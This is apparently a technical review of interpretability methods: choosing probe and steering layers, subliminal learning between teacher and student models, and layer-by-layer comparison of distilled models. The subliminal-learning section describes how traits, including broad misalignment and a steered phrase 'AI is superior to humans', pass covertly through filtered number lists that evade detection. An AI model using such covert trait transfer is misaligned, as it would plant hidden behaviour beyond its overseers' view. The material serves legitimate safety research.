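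| Model and property | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, emotion | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, emotion | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, emotion | 10 | 19 |
| Whisper, sex or gender | 9 | 23 |
| HuBERT, age | 13 | 12 |

The rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit was 0.004 in the Whisper case and 0.64 in the HuBERT case, so the relationship depends on the model and property.

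Wang, Dang and colleagues report a roughly 26-fold gap in steering effect, but they compared steering at four layers of Qwen with steering at layer 27 alone. When they steered one layer at a time, the probability of joy in the output rose by 0.152 at layer 18 and 0.021 at layer 27, a sevenfold difference with overlapping confidence intervals. At layer 27, steering with a random direction worked as well as steering with the real one. Layer 27 is the last layer, which may explain why steering there had so little effect.

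The distance between the peaks also exaggerates the disagreement. In Qwen, the probe had already reached 95% of its maximum accuracy at layer 20, the best steering layer. Across the three models, the correlation between the curves was 0.36 to 0.55, above the 0.30 limit the study set for dissociation. The results met only the criterion based on peak distance. The study also proposes that the best steering layer always lies between about half and three quarters of the way up the model. Three models are too few to establish this, and in MiniCPM even steering at four layers had no clear effect on joy.

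*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports the most severe failure. A trained probe exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, so the layer where it peaked meant little. On sequences such as months of the year, steering at that layer raised the probability of the target word by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. On arithmetic, steering at the probe's peak did nearly as well as steering at the best layer (0.113 against 0.130). The layer where the logit lens was most accurate matched the best steering layer in both cases. But the goal of steering was to promote a single next token, which suits the logit lens, and the sequence result used only ten examples of the target.

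Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, provide the main evidence for using readability to choose which layer to steer. For five behaviours in three models, they ranked layers by Cohen's d along the difference of means. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement, and picking the best of the top three layers on validation data achieved 97%. One exception was hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering raised accuracy at producing the target behaviour from 0.36 to 0.48 at the top-ranked layer and to 0.80 at the best layer. The search covered only layers 10 to 31, which excluded early layers where a probe can do well but steering usually has little effect.

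The studies disagree less about the steering effects achieved than about the layer numbers. In Sadeghi and Becker's six combinations, steering at the best reading layer gives 68% to 94% of the largest effect, with a median of 75%, close to Hundia and colleagues' 83%. Readability is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist layers in the middle of a model. It can fail badly when the probe curve is flat, because the peak may then fall at either end of the model.

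### Choosing a layer by its steering effect

A more direct method is to steer at each candidate layer and measure the result. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses this method to choose where to extract vectors for character traits:

1. Compute a trait vector at each candidate layer.
2. Steer in both directions on 20 new prompts, at four strengths scaled to the layer's mean activation length.
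3. Keep the largest strength at which at least 90% of the answers are coherent at *every* candidate layer.
4. Have another model compare steered and unsteered answers for the trait, without telling it which is which.

A layer that tolerates stronger steering might do better at its own limit. For Qwen, layer 14 scored 0.589 with 90.4% coherence, and layer 16 scored 0.561 with 93.2%. A difference this small on 20 prompts doesn't establish that layer 14 is better. In all four models, the chosen layer also gave the best detection results within the tested range, so the same layer can be the best choice for both detection and steering.

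*SteeringSafety* (2025) instead searches over both layer and strength on validation data. In most of its tests, it discards any direction that changes next-token predictions on ordinary prompts by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. This limits side effects, but a low divergence on the next token doesn't guarantee a long answer will stay coherent. It searches only between 25% and 80% of the model's depth, so it would miss late peaks like the one for sentiment in Qwen.

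### Reporting a mismatch

A report should plot the probe and steering curves over the same layers, with error bars, and use the same direction, token and reading site for both. If the best probe and the best steering vector are different directions, a second probe curve using the steering vector shows how much of the mismatch between the curves comes from depth. The report should also include a random-direction baseline for steering and results at several steering strengths, since the best layer may change with strength.

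A researcher can compare the best layer for probing with the best layer for steering by dividing the steering effect at the first by the steering effect at the second. This ratio is a more useful summary than the number of layers between them, provided that the researcher chooses both layers on validation data.

Ranges of layers describe such results better than single layers. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was at least 0.946 at every tested layer from 10 to 20, while adding the difference of means had its largest effects at layers 8 to 14. These results don't justify saying that the model "stores truth at layer 14" or "decides at layer 10". The steering result shows that a change at layer 10 can influence the answer. Ablation would test whether the model normally depends on that direction at that layer.

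## Finding a teacher's trait in the layers of its student

In experiments on *subliminal learning*, one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In some versions, the researcher also chooses the layer at which the trait enters. Researchers can therefore compare depth profiles with a partly known answer, as they can in the experiments on hidden trees.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, used a system prompt (text that precedes the conversation) to tell a model, the *teacher*, that it loved owls, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the *student*, on the rest. The student never received the system prompt, but after training it named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. Preferences for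 other animals and for trees passed from teacher to student in the same way, as did broad misalignment. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning. Neither the researchers nor other language models could find signs of the traits in the data.

This set-up suits layer-by-layer studies. The student never trains on text about owls, so if its activations shift towards an owl direction, the shift must have another cause. Both models start from the same weights, so a researcher can subtract one model's activations from the other's, coordinate by coordinate. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no trait, shows the effect of training on number lists alone. If the teacher gets its trait from a steering vector instead of a prompt, the researcher also knows exactly where in the network the influence entered.

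### The activation shift and the alignment score

Run the same $n$ prompts through the student and through the original model, and save the activation after layer $l$ for each. The mean activation shift is

$$\bar\delta_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\left[h_l^{\text{student}}(p) - h_l^{\text{original}}(p)\right].$$

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, compare this shift with a vector $v$ that represents the teacher's trait. Their *alignment score* is the cosine similarity

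$$A_l = \frac{\bar\delta_l \cdot v}{\lVert \bar\delta_l \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Take a two-dimensional stream with $v = (3, 4)$ and two prompts. At layer 10, the first prompt gives $(10, 2)$ in the original model and $(11, 5)$ in the student, a shift of $(1, 3)$. The second gives $(4, 7)$ and $(9, 8)$, a shift of $(5, 1)$. The mean shift is $(3, 2)$, and the score is

$$A_{10} = \frac{3 \times 3 + 2 \times 4}{\sqrt{13} \times 5} = 0.94.$$

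Suppose that by layer 12 the student's mean shift has gained a further $(8, -6)$, which is at right angles to $v$. The mean shift is now $(11, -4)$, and the score falls to 0.29, yet the shift still extends 3.4 units along $v$, as it did at layer 10. The alignment score can therefore fall because other changes outweigh the trait's component, even if that component hasn't faded. In early layers, the score can be high because a tiny shift happens to point along $v$. Plotting the component along $v$ next to the cosine would reveal both cases.

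A student that perfectly copied a vector added at layer 14 would have no shift in earlier layers and a score of 1 at layer 14. The score would usually decline in later layers as they responded to the vector and added their own changes.

### Teachers steered at chosen layers

For each trait, Morgulis and Hewitt trained a vector to make the model likely to answer with a target word such as "owl" or a phrase such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". They added the vector to every token's residual stream in a window of consecutive layers while the teacher generated its numbers. They fine-tuned the students on 10,000 number lists with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank additions to them.

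The researchers tried five starting layers for the window of steered layers in each of four models: Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini. When the window started later, the student's alignment score also peaked at a later layer. When they subtracted the vector in the teacher instead of adding it, the student generally shifted in the opposite direction. They also plotted the steered teacher's own score, which is a fairer standard for judging the student than a perfect spike at one layer, because the teacher receives another copy of the vector at each steered layer and its alignment can build up gradually.

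This is the best evidence that a student can inherit a change at the depth where the teacher had it, because when the researchers moved the change to different layers of the teacher, the student's change moved too. The curves average six traits over two random seeds, so they support the trend more firmly than the position of any single peak. The shift was also strong for questions unrelated to animals, such as "What is the capital of Bulgaria?", so the student adds something close to a constant vector to whatever it processes.

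Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, steered their teachers at a single layer, 14 in Gemma 2B and 21 in Llama 3.1 8B. To build the vector for cats, they took the activation after the prompt "Tell me about cats" and subtracted the average activation for the same prompt across 55 animals. They trained students on 30,000 number lists from the steered teachers, then fed each student number lists from an unbiased model and averaged its shift over the tokens. The alignment score peaked sharply at the steered layer in both models. Translating the shift into vocabulary, much as the logit lens does, gave "Cats", "CAT" and similar tokens. The curves come only from cat students, but because the teachers were steered at one layer, it is easy to judge whether the peak matches that layer.

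Both studies tested how precisely the teacher's vector can be recovered from its numbers. They froze the original model and trained only a single vector, added to its residual stream, to predict those numbers. In Morgulis and Hewitt's version, the trained vector for owls in Qwen had a cosine of 0.80 with the teacher's vector, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. The cosine was 0.97 for "AI is superior to humans" but only 0.16 for a phrase about the hopelessness of everything, so recovery isn't reliable for every trait. In Hadley and Gultepe's version, the trained vector transferred animal preferences more strongly than LoRA did.

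### Teachers with a system prompt

The peak disappeared when Hadley and Gultepe gave the teacher a system prompt instead of a vector. The students of prompted teachers still acquired the trait, and in Llama they named the target animal almost every time, more often than the students of steered teachers did. But their shifts were only slightly similar to the cat vector, and only just before the output. In most cases, translating the shifts into vocabulary gave tokens with no clear link to the animal. Training a single vector on the prompted teachers' data also failed to transfer the trait. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that the students of steered teachers imitate a steering vector and those of prompted teachers do not.

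Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a system prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector and that the student learns a similar vector. Their teacher vector is the average difference that the trait prompt makes to the original model's activations, compared with a neutral prompt:

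$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \operatorname{mean}_p\left[h^{\text{original}}(\text{trait prompt} + p) - h^{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt} + p)\right].$$

The prompts $p$ are requests for numbers. The student vector is the activation shift on the same requests when both models have the neutral prompt. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the cosine between the student's shift and the teacher vector rose steadily for every trait. For control students, trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the cosine stayed near 0.1.

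They then tested the vectors by intervention, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Adding the student vector to the original model made it express the trait. When they replaced the student's component along this vector with the original model's, the student lost over half of its trait behaviour. They also removed the teacher vector from a prompted teacher while it wrote its numbers, and students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When they instead added the vector to a teacher with no trait prompt, its numbers did transmit the trait.

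Blank and colleagues also offer an explanation of how training on numbers can pass on a preference for cats. Adding a vector to a model's activations changes what it writes about animals, but it also changes the model's digit choices in arbitrary ways. The filter removes the text about animals but leaves the digit choices. A student with the same weights can reproduce those choices by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In support of this, adding half the teacher vector to the original model lowered its loss on the teacher's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682 per token. This reduction is about a third of what the cat prompt gives, so the vector captures some, but far from all, of the prompt's effect on numbers.

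### Why the prompted results disagree

The table lists how each study measured alignment.

| | Morgulis and Hewitt | Hadley and Gultepe | Blank and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the trait | Steering in a window of layers | Steering at one layer, or a prompt | Mainly a prompt |
| Reference vector | Trained to produce a target answer | From "Tell me about cats", minus the average animal | Effect of the trait prompt on number requests |
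| Token | Last token of the prompt | Average over the tokens of number lists | Marker that opens the model's turn |
| Layers | Each layer, one fixed vector | Each layer, one fixed vector | Average over all layers |

The reference vectors probably explain much of the disagreement about alignment. A system prompt such as "You love cats" does more than activate the concept of a cat. It also tells the model that it has a strong preference and should express it in every answer, and a prompt about dogs does the same. Suppose the prompt's effect on number requests consists of a shared part of length 5 and a cat part of length 1, at right angles to each other. A student that copies both perfectly has a cosine of 1 with Blank and colleagues' kind of vector. With a pure cat vector, like Hadley and Gultepe's, the cosine is only

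$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{5^2 + 1^2}} = 0.20.$$

The same arithmetic raises a doubt about Blank and colleagues' result. The vector of a dog-loving teacher's student would have a cosine of $25/26 = 0.96$ with the *cat* teacher's vector, because the shared part dominates both. Comparison with control students trained on neutral numbers can't rule this out, since their teacher had no preference of any kind. Blank and colleagues therefore centred the teacher vectors by subtracting their average over all traits, and did the same for the student vectors. Matching pairs still had a high cosine, while mismatched pairs were typically near zero. This is better evidence for a trait-specific direction than the contrast with the controls. Hadley and Gultepe centred their reference vector across animals but not the student's shift, so a large shared part in the shift could have hidden a small cat component.

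The choice of token could matter as well. A steered teacher has the vector added at every token, so averaging over the tokens in a list of numbers preserves it. A prompt may affect some tokens more than others. If a student's shift along the trait direction is strong at the marker that opens its turn but weak at most digits, Blank and colleagues would detect it, while Hadley and Gultepe's averaging would largely hide it.

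How the studies handled layers explains the missing peak but not the low scores. A system prompt changes the activations at every layer, and the direction of its effect can differ between layers, so a student that copied these changes would have a broad profile. Hadley and Gultepe compared every layer with a vector from layer 14 or 21, which suits a teacher steered at that layer but may be the wrong reference for other layers. It should still have been a reasonable reference at its own layer, but the prompted students did not align with it there either. Blank and colleagues' average can't reveal a peak, because a cosine of 0.5 at every layer gives the same result as a cosine of 1 at half the layers and 0 at the rest.

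None of this explains why the trained vectors failed, since they needed no reference vector, choice of token or cosine. Hadley and Gultepe trained a vector to help predict a prompted teacher's numbers, but it did not transfer the trait. Morgulis and Hewitt also report that their recovery method failed for prompted teachers in preliminary experiments. Both methods may have been too restrictive. Hadley and Gultepe's vector acted at a single layer, and Morgulis and Hewitt's was the same at every layer in its window, whereas LoRA can make a different change at each layer. Adding the mean of those changes to the model may make it express the trait, even if training a single vector from scratch would not find that mean.

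Blank and colleagues' claim is also weaker than their title suggests. They acknowledge that in Qwen the student vector reproduces only part of the cat preference, and that removing the vector leaves some of the preference in place. They also added 0.6 times the layer-10 vector at each of Qwen's 28 layers, which adds up to about 17 times the original vector by the top of the model, before counting how the layers respond. The result shows that the direction can produce the trait, but not that the student's own, smaller shift would produce it alone.

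*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for Blank and colleagues. The researchers used a Qwen model that processes both text and images, and trained students on 100,000 number lists from prompted teachers. In 53 of 56 students, activations for unrelated pictures, averaged over layers 24 to 32 of 36, moved towards those for pictures of the trait. For animals and colours, the average move was 5.4% of the distance between pictures of the trait and pictures of related things. The researchers then averaged each student's shift over text tokens and added the result to every token of the original model. This moved the pictures' activations about twice as far as the student's own training had. A constant vector can therefore carry the effect of a prompt in this model, although the vectors added at several layers again reinforce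 one another.

The studies also used different models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no transfer from prompted teachers in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Hadley and Gultepe's prompted students reached nearly 100%. The second study used three times as many number lists and different training settings. If the training setup can determine whether the trait transfers at all, it could also determine whether the student learns a single vector or something more complicated. The clearest test would train one set of prompted students and score them against both reference vectors, at every layer and at several tokens, after subtracting the average over students trained for other animals.

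### Which layers matter in a prompted student

Each of Blank and colleagues' interventions uses a vector from a particular layer, so they might seem to show where the trait is. The layers listed below are the ones they chose for number lists.

| Test | Qwen: vector from layer | Qwen: applied at | Gemma: vector from layer | Gemma: applied at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the teacher vector while writing numbers | 23 | 23 | 28 | 28 |
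| Remove the teacher vector while writing numbers | 20 | All layers | 10 | 10 |
| Add the student vector to the original model | 10 | All layers | 18 | All layers |
| Replace the student's component | 10 | All layers | 18 | 18 |

They selected the best-performing layer for the student vector on held-out data and also varied the strength and the tokens between tests. For Qwen, the student vector came from layer 8 or 23, depending on the test, when the teacher wrote code, and from layer 12 or 16 when the teacher had learned its preference by fine-tuning. This is a reasonable test of whether *some* direction can produce or suppress the trait. It provides little evidence about depth, because the selected layers range over more than half of the model and many of the interventions acted on all layers at once.

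Nief and colleagues located the effect more directly by switching the LoRA additions on and off for particular tokens and layers. Their Qwen students trained and answered questions with the model's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". The students kept most of their preference for cats or eagles when the additions were active only at the "Qwen" token, but very little of it when the additions were active everywhere except that token. At the "Qwen" token, the additions to the feed-forward networks in the first half of the layers were enough to preserve the preference.

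They also copied the outputs of these early feed-forward networks into the original model, which ran with a different system prompt. This produced the trait when done at many positions in the text, but not when done at the last token before the answer. The signal apparently has to enter earlier in the text so that attention can move it to where the model writes its answer.

This result depends on the context. At one LoRA setting, owl students mentioned owls in 21.4% of answers with the Qwen prompt and 1.0% with an empty one, compared with 1.3% for the original model. When the researchers trained students with an empty system prompt, the effect moved to the markers that structure the conversation, which are present in both training and testing. So the effect occurs at the "Qwen" token because that text is in every training example and in the test, not because the model naturally represents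 owls there.

The early feed-forward result and the alignment scores measure different things, so their depth profiles can differ within the same student. Nief and colleagues found where the trained weights must act to produce the preference. An alignment score measures how closely the total shift at a layer resembles a reference vector, and that shift includes everything earlier layers added and everything attention moved between tokens.

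The same caution applies to training only part of a model. Earlier work on text models suggested that training the first layer alone can be enough for subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this with a preference for pandas in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The preference moved 2.58 points in the wrong direction, although training all the language layers had transferred it. Only two students were trained this way, so the failure may not be general. Even a success would show only that a change in the first layer can start the transfer, since every later layer would still respond to that change.

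### A representation without the behaviour

A student can inherit a change from its teacher without expressing the trait. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether students inherit a teacher's preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions. Students did in seven of eight models, with shifts ranging from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, the bias corresponded to a direction in the late layers, and steering along it changed the model's choices. The late location is plausible because, as with sentiment, the model only has to make certain tokens more likely. A preference for owls that has to affect answers to many different questions may depend on earlier layers.

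In Phi-3-medium, the study found a clear direction for the letter bias that responded to steering, but the student did not choose the letter more often. The direction might be too weak to outweigh the other influences on the model's answers. Testing only the student's answers would have missed the inherited change.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found a similar gap with owls. The researchers fine-tuned teachers to prefer owls and passed the trait down three chains, each with ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B students trained on numbers generated by the previous model. In the tenth generation, 21.1% of answers mentioned owls under the default system prompt and none did under an empty one. The activations still projected positively onto the teachers' direction for every test prompt. To avoid circularity, the researchers built each chain's direction from the teachers of the other two.

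The projection was positive at all 28 layers under the default prompt, so its sign can't single out a layer. Steering the original model produced owls in the output most easily at layer 26, but the student's training may have made its main change at a different layer.

### Traces on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of fine-tuning without knowing the trait in advance. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through a fine-tuned model and its original, and averaged the activation shift at each of the first five tokens. They used the model itself to translate these shifts into words. For a Qwen2.5-7B student that had learned to love cats from number lists, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the shift during generation, the model responded to a request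 for a joke about a barista with one about a "cozy cat coffee".

The readable trace seems to conflict with Hadley and Gultepe's finding that prompted shifts were uninterpretable. The difference could come from the model, the translation method or the use of the first five tokens instead of an average over a whole list. The readable trace was also found in only one cat student, the only subliminal model among the 33 that Minder and colleagues studied.

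Minder and colleagues read only the middle layer, so their result doesn't include a depth profile, but it suggests caution in interpreting all the profiles in this area. The traces also appeared in models fine-tuned on false facts, bad advice and word games, and mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed them. Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting, because a constant shift is an easy way to reduce the loss when every training example shares the same hidden theme. Subliminal students train only on number lists, so their constant shifts may be much clearer than those of a model distilled on varied data. A weak profile in a student trained on varied data would therefore not rule out an inherited trait.

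### Limits from the training conditions

The alignment profiles and the interventions on prompted students all come from models trained with LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that transfer from prompted teachers rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning. But Morgulis and Hewitt did find transfer with full fine-tuning when they used steered teachers, as did Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) in a small model, Pythia-160M, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Subliminal learning therefore does not require LoRA, but LoRA may still affect where the changes appear. In a test with steered teachers, Blank and colleagues found alignments above 0.5 with LoRA and above 0.3 with full fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that alignment peaks at the same layer with both methods.

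The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, matters less for interpreting the profiles. Blank and colleagues found that the trait transferred with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent. The three other groups did transfer it with plain gradient descent, in some cases only with a much higher learning rate. Adam is therefore not strictly required, but the two optimizers may or may not produce students with the same depth profile.

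A more basic limit is that the method depends on the teacher and student sharing their starting weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves a student with the same initial weights towards the teacher. In their experiments, transfer mostly failed when the two models had different origins. Tang and colleagues found much weaker transfer between independently initialized models. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs beat every control, by a median of 35 percentage points, compared with 19% and a median of 0.8 points when the initial weights and order of training data differed. In such pairs the teacher's vector has no fixed meaning in the student's coordinates, so the alignment score can't be used without a way to translate between the two spaces.

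### The trait, the activation change and imitation

A student can reproduce a teacher's activation change without acquiring any recognizable trait. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, which have no meaning, and trained students on the numbers those teachers generated. The students' activations shifted toward the random vectors at the steered layer, just as they did for vectors that represented pirates or Shakespeare. The steering experiments therefore locate a copied activation change. Whether that change also produces a trait depends on what the vector does to the original model. Across 16 animal preferences in Qwen, students tended to acquire the ones that steering could induce, with a correlation of 0.75. Tang and colleagues found a similar relationship in Pythia, but could no longer detect it after controlling for the strength of the teacher's own preference.

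It is also unclear what the students inherit. Amjith and colleagues trained some students from teachers that loved cats and others from teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the two groups named cats 42% and 39% of the time, compared with 8% for the original model. The students seem to have acquired the concept of cats more than a love of them. The result was different for the colour crimson. Students named it as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. In the image activations, however, the students moved towards crimson in both cases. A direction from pictures of crimson things can locate the concept, but it can't distinguish a preference from an aversion.

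Neither finding locates a general disposition to imitate the teacher, which would make a student reproduce more of the teacher's behaviour than the training data and the copied vector account for. Cloud and colleagues' theorem doesn't imply that such a disposition exists, because it describes the direction of a weight update, and a student can move closer to its teacher without representing the teacher or a goal of copying it. The shared component that Blank and colleagues subtracted isn't evidence for the disposition either, since training on number lists or copying the effect of any "You love…" prompt could produce the same component. One test would be to give a teacher two unrelated traits, remove the vector for the first from the student, and measure whether the second survives. A stronger test would be to change the teacher after the student's training and check whether the student learns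 the new behaviour faster from that teacher than from another model equally similar to the student. If it did, researchers could look for a direction that predicts the difference and plot that direction by layer.

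## Comparing distilled models with their base models and teachers by layer

The hidden traits of subliminal learning are an unusual product of distillation. Developers mostly distil models openly, to make a large model cheaper to run or to teach a small one to reason. In the classic method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, give the basic loss as

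$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x)\big)\right],$$

which is zero when the two models make identical predictions on every text $x$. It contains no term for the activations, so a student can reach a low loss with quite different internal computations. DeepSeek used a simpler method for its distilled reasoning models, fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples curated with its large model R1.

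A distilled model can derive from two models, its teacher and the base model it started from. Its similarity to the base model may be left over from before distillation.

### Matching layers between models

DistilGPT-2 has six layers and its teacher, GPT-2, has twelve. With layers numbered from zero, *same-index* matching compares student layer 5 with teacher layer 5, while *proportional* matching compares it with teacher layer 11, because both are last. Proportional matching maps student layer $d$ to teacher layer $11d/5$, so student layers 3 and 4 map to 6.6 and 8.8.

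Faumi and Sumanathilaka, who compared these two models in October 2026, treat the fractions inconsistently. Their formula rounds down to teacher layers 6 and 8, but the list of pairs beside it has 7 and 9. Their table of logit-lens results uses 6 and 8, and it is unclear which pairs they used for their similarity scores.

Even when two models have the same number of layers, layer 14 of one may not closely match layer 14 of the other. In *Latent-MOPD*, Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter student with two groups of possible teachers before any distillation, all with 28 layers. Teachers from the student's own lineage had activations similar to the student's at most depths and differed mainly near the output. The student's similarity to larger teachers with a separate training history dropped sharply in the middle layers.

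Comparing every student layer with every teacher layer is safer than assuming which layers match best. With a 6-layer student and a 12-layer teacher, this gives 72 pairs, and picking the highest score among them introduces the same selection bias as picking the best probe layer.

### Centred kernel alignment

A cosine between two models' activations can't be computed if the activations have different numbers of dimensions, and it may be meaningless if their coordinates are unrelated. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) instead compares how the two models arrange the same inputs. *MIPIC* (2026) describes this as a shift from individual coordinates to pairwise similarities.

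Run the same $m$ texts through both models. Let $X$ hold one model's activations at one layer, with a row for each text, and let $Y$ hold the other's. Subtract the mean from every column. The matrix $XX^\top$ then contains the dot product between every pair of texts in the first model, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine between these two matrices, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. In the linear version,

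$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either model's activations, or multiplying them all by a constant, leaves it unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does change it, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes.

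A teacher's probe can fail on its student even when the CKA between their activations is 1, because CKA doesn't change under rotation. For example, rotating the activations by 90 degrees in a plane that contains the probe's direction could reduce the probe's accuracy to chance.

High-variance directions also dominate the score. Suppose each model has two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The first coordinate is the same in both models and the second is completely unrelated. Then

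$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 1^2} = 0.9999.$$

A student could lose everything in the second coordinate, perhaps including the property under study, with almost no effect on CKA.

With few texts, the ordinary formula gives high scores even to noise. For independent noise in $p$ dimensions and $m$ texts, the score averages about $p/(m+p)$, which is 0.43 for 1,000 texts and GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Faumi and Sumanathilaka therefore used a debiased version.

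Separately trained models can have similar layers, so a high CKA score between a student and its teacher could come from similar training data alone. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) chose CKA partly because Kornblith and colleagues had found a strong correspondence between layers of models with different starting weights.

### GPT-2 and its half-depth student

Faumi and Sumanathilaka ran 1,000 short stories through both models and averaged each story's activations over its tokens.

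| Part of the stack | CKA, proportional matching | CKA, same-index matching |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Middle | 0.967 | 0.908 |
| Late | 0.790 | 0.314 |

The 0.314 is for layer 5 of both models. The student's last layer resembles the teacher's last layer much more than it resembles the teacher's layer 5, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student compresses the teacher's computation instead of cutting it short.

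The starting weights explain at least part of this. DistilGPT-2 began as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2. If the copy included the embeddings and layer 0, the untrained student's activations at layer 0 were identical to the teacher's, with a CKA of 1. The 0.9998 would then reflect a tiny loss of similarity during training. The untrained student's score in later layers is unknown, because skipping layers changed the input to the copied ones. Comparing the untrained student with GPT-2 would take little compute and would show how much of the 0.790 came from distillation.

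Faumi and Sumanathilaka also tested two circuits, which are sets of attention heads and feed-forward networks that together perform a task. In one task, the model reads a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". GPT-2 preferred the right name in 94.8% of cases and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. DistilGPT-2 may favour whichever name appears twice, but they did not test this.

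The other task is to continue "The siege lasted from the year 1641 to the year 16" with a number above 41. DistilGPT-2 gave valid numbers a total probability of 0.750, compared with 0.855 for its teacher, GPT-2. The largest direct contributions to the answer came from layer 9 in GPT-2 and layer 4 in DistilGPT-2. Head 1 in DistilGPT-2's layer 4 had nearly the same attention pattern as head 1 in GPT-2's layer 9, with a mean correlation of 0.945.

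### Copied heads

Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this move active remapping, but the head numbers suggest a simpler explanation. Haskins and Adams matched heads in the same two models by their attention patterns on the names task and on sequences of numerals.

| Role of the head | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects numerals | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 |
| Moves numerals to the last token | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 |
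| Computes the next numeral | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 |
| Attends to the previous token | Layer 4, head 11 | Layer 2, head 11 |
| Finds duplicate tokens | Layer 0, head 1 | Layer 0, head 5 |
| Finds a name's earlier occurrence | Layer 5, head 5 | Layer 3, head 10 |
| Copies the right name | Layer 9, head 9 | Layer 5, head 2 |
| Detects similar items | Layer 1, head 5 | None found |

Heads within a layer have no natural order. If the student had learned its heads from scratch, each would have a one-in-twelve chance of sharing its counterpart's number, and four or more matches out of seven would occur about one time in 700. The four matches also pair teacher layers 4, 7 and 9 with student layers 2, 3 and 4, as in Faumi and Sumanathilaka's list. The most likely explanation is that DistilGPT-2 started with copies of teacher layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, including these heads, and that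 distillation preserved the heads without moving them.

This account could explain why Haskins and Adams found no head for similar items in DistilGPT-2 or DistilBERT. They suggest that students discard the head because it isn't crucial, but in both teachers it is in layer 1, which a student built from layers 0, 2, 4 and so on would never receive.

Copying also weakens the explanation for the lost circuit. Faumi and Sumanathilaka count 19 heads of the names circuit as absent from the student because those heads are in teacher layers 6 to 11. But if the student's top three layers began as copies of teacher layers 7, 9 and 11, the student started with several of these heads, including three of the five that copy the right name. One of those three is head 2 of layer 11, and Haskins and Adams's best match for this role in the student is head 2 of its last layer. The student does fail the task,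 but this may not be because it has too few layers to hold the circuit's upper half. Patching the student's available heads restored almost none of the behaviour, but this test may have used the wrong heads, since it selected them by the teacher's layer numbers.

### Probe curves and reliance on single heads

Haskins and Adams trained linear probes on the numeral task at every layer of both models. The probes took as input the residual stream between attention and the feed-forward network.

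| Property | Probe accuracy in GPT-2 | Probe accuracy in DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| A given numeral in the sequence | About 73% at layer 5, 100% from layer 6 | About 95% at layer 3, 100% from layer 4 |
| The whole sequence, at the last token | 8% at layer 5, 41% at layer 6, 70% at layer 7 | 5% at layer 2, 60% at layer 3 |
| The next numeral | 29% at layer 7, 75% at layer 8, 94% at layer 9 | Peak of 78% at layer 4 |

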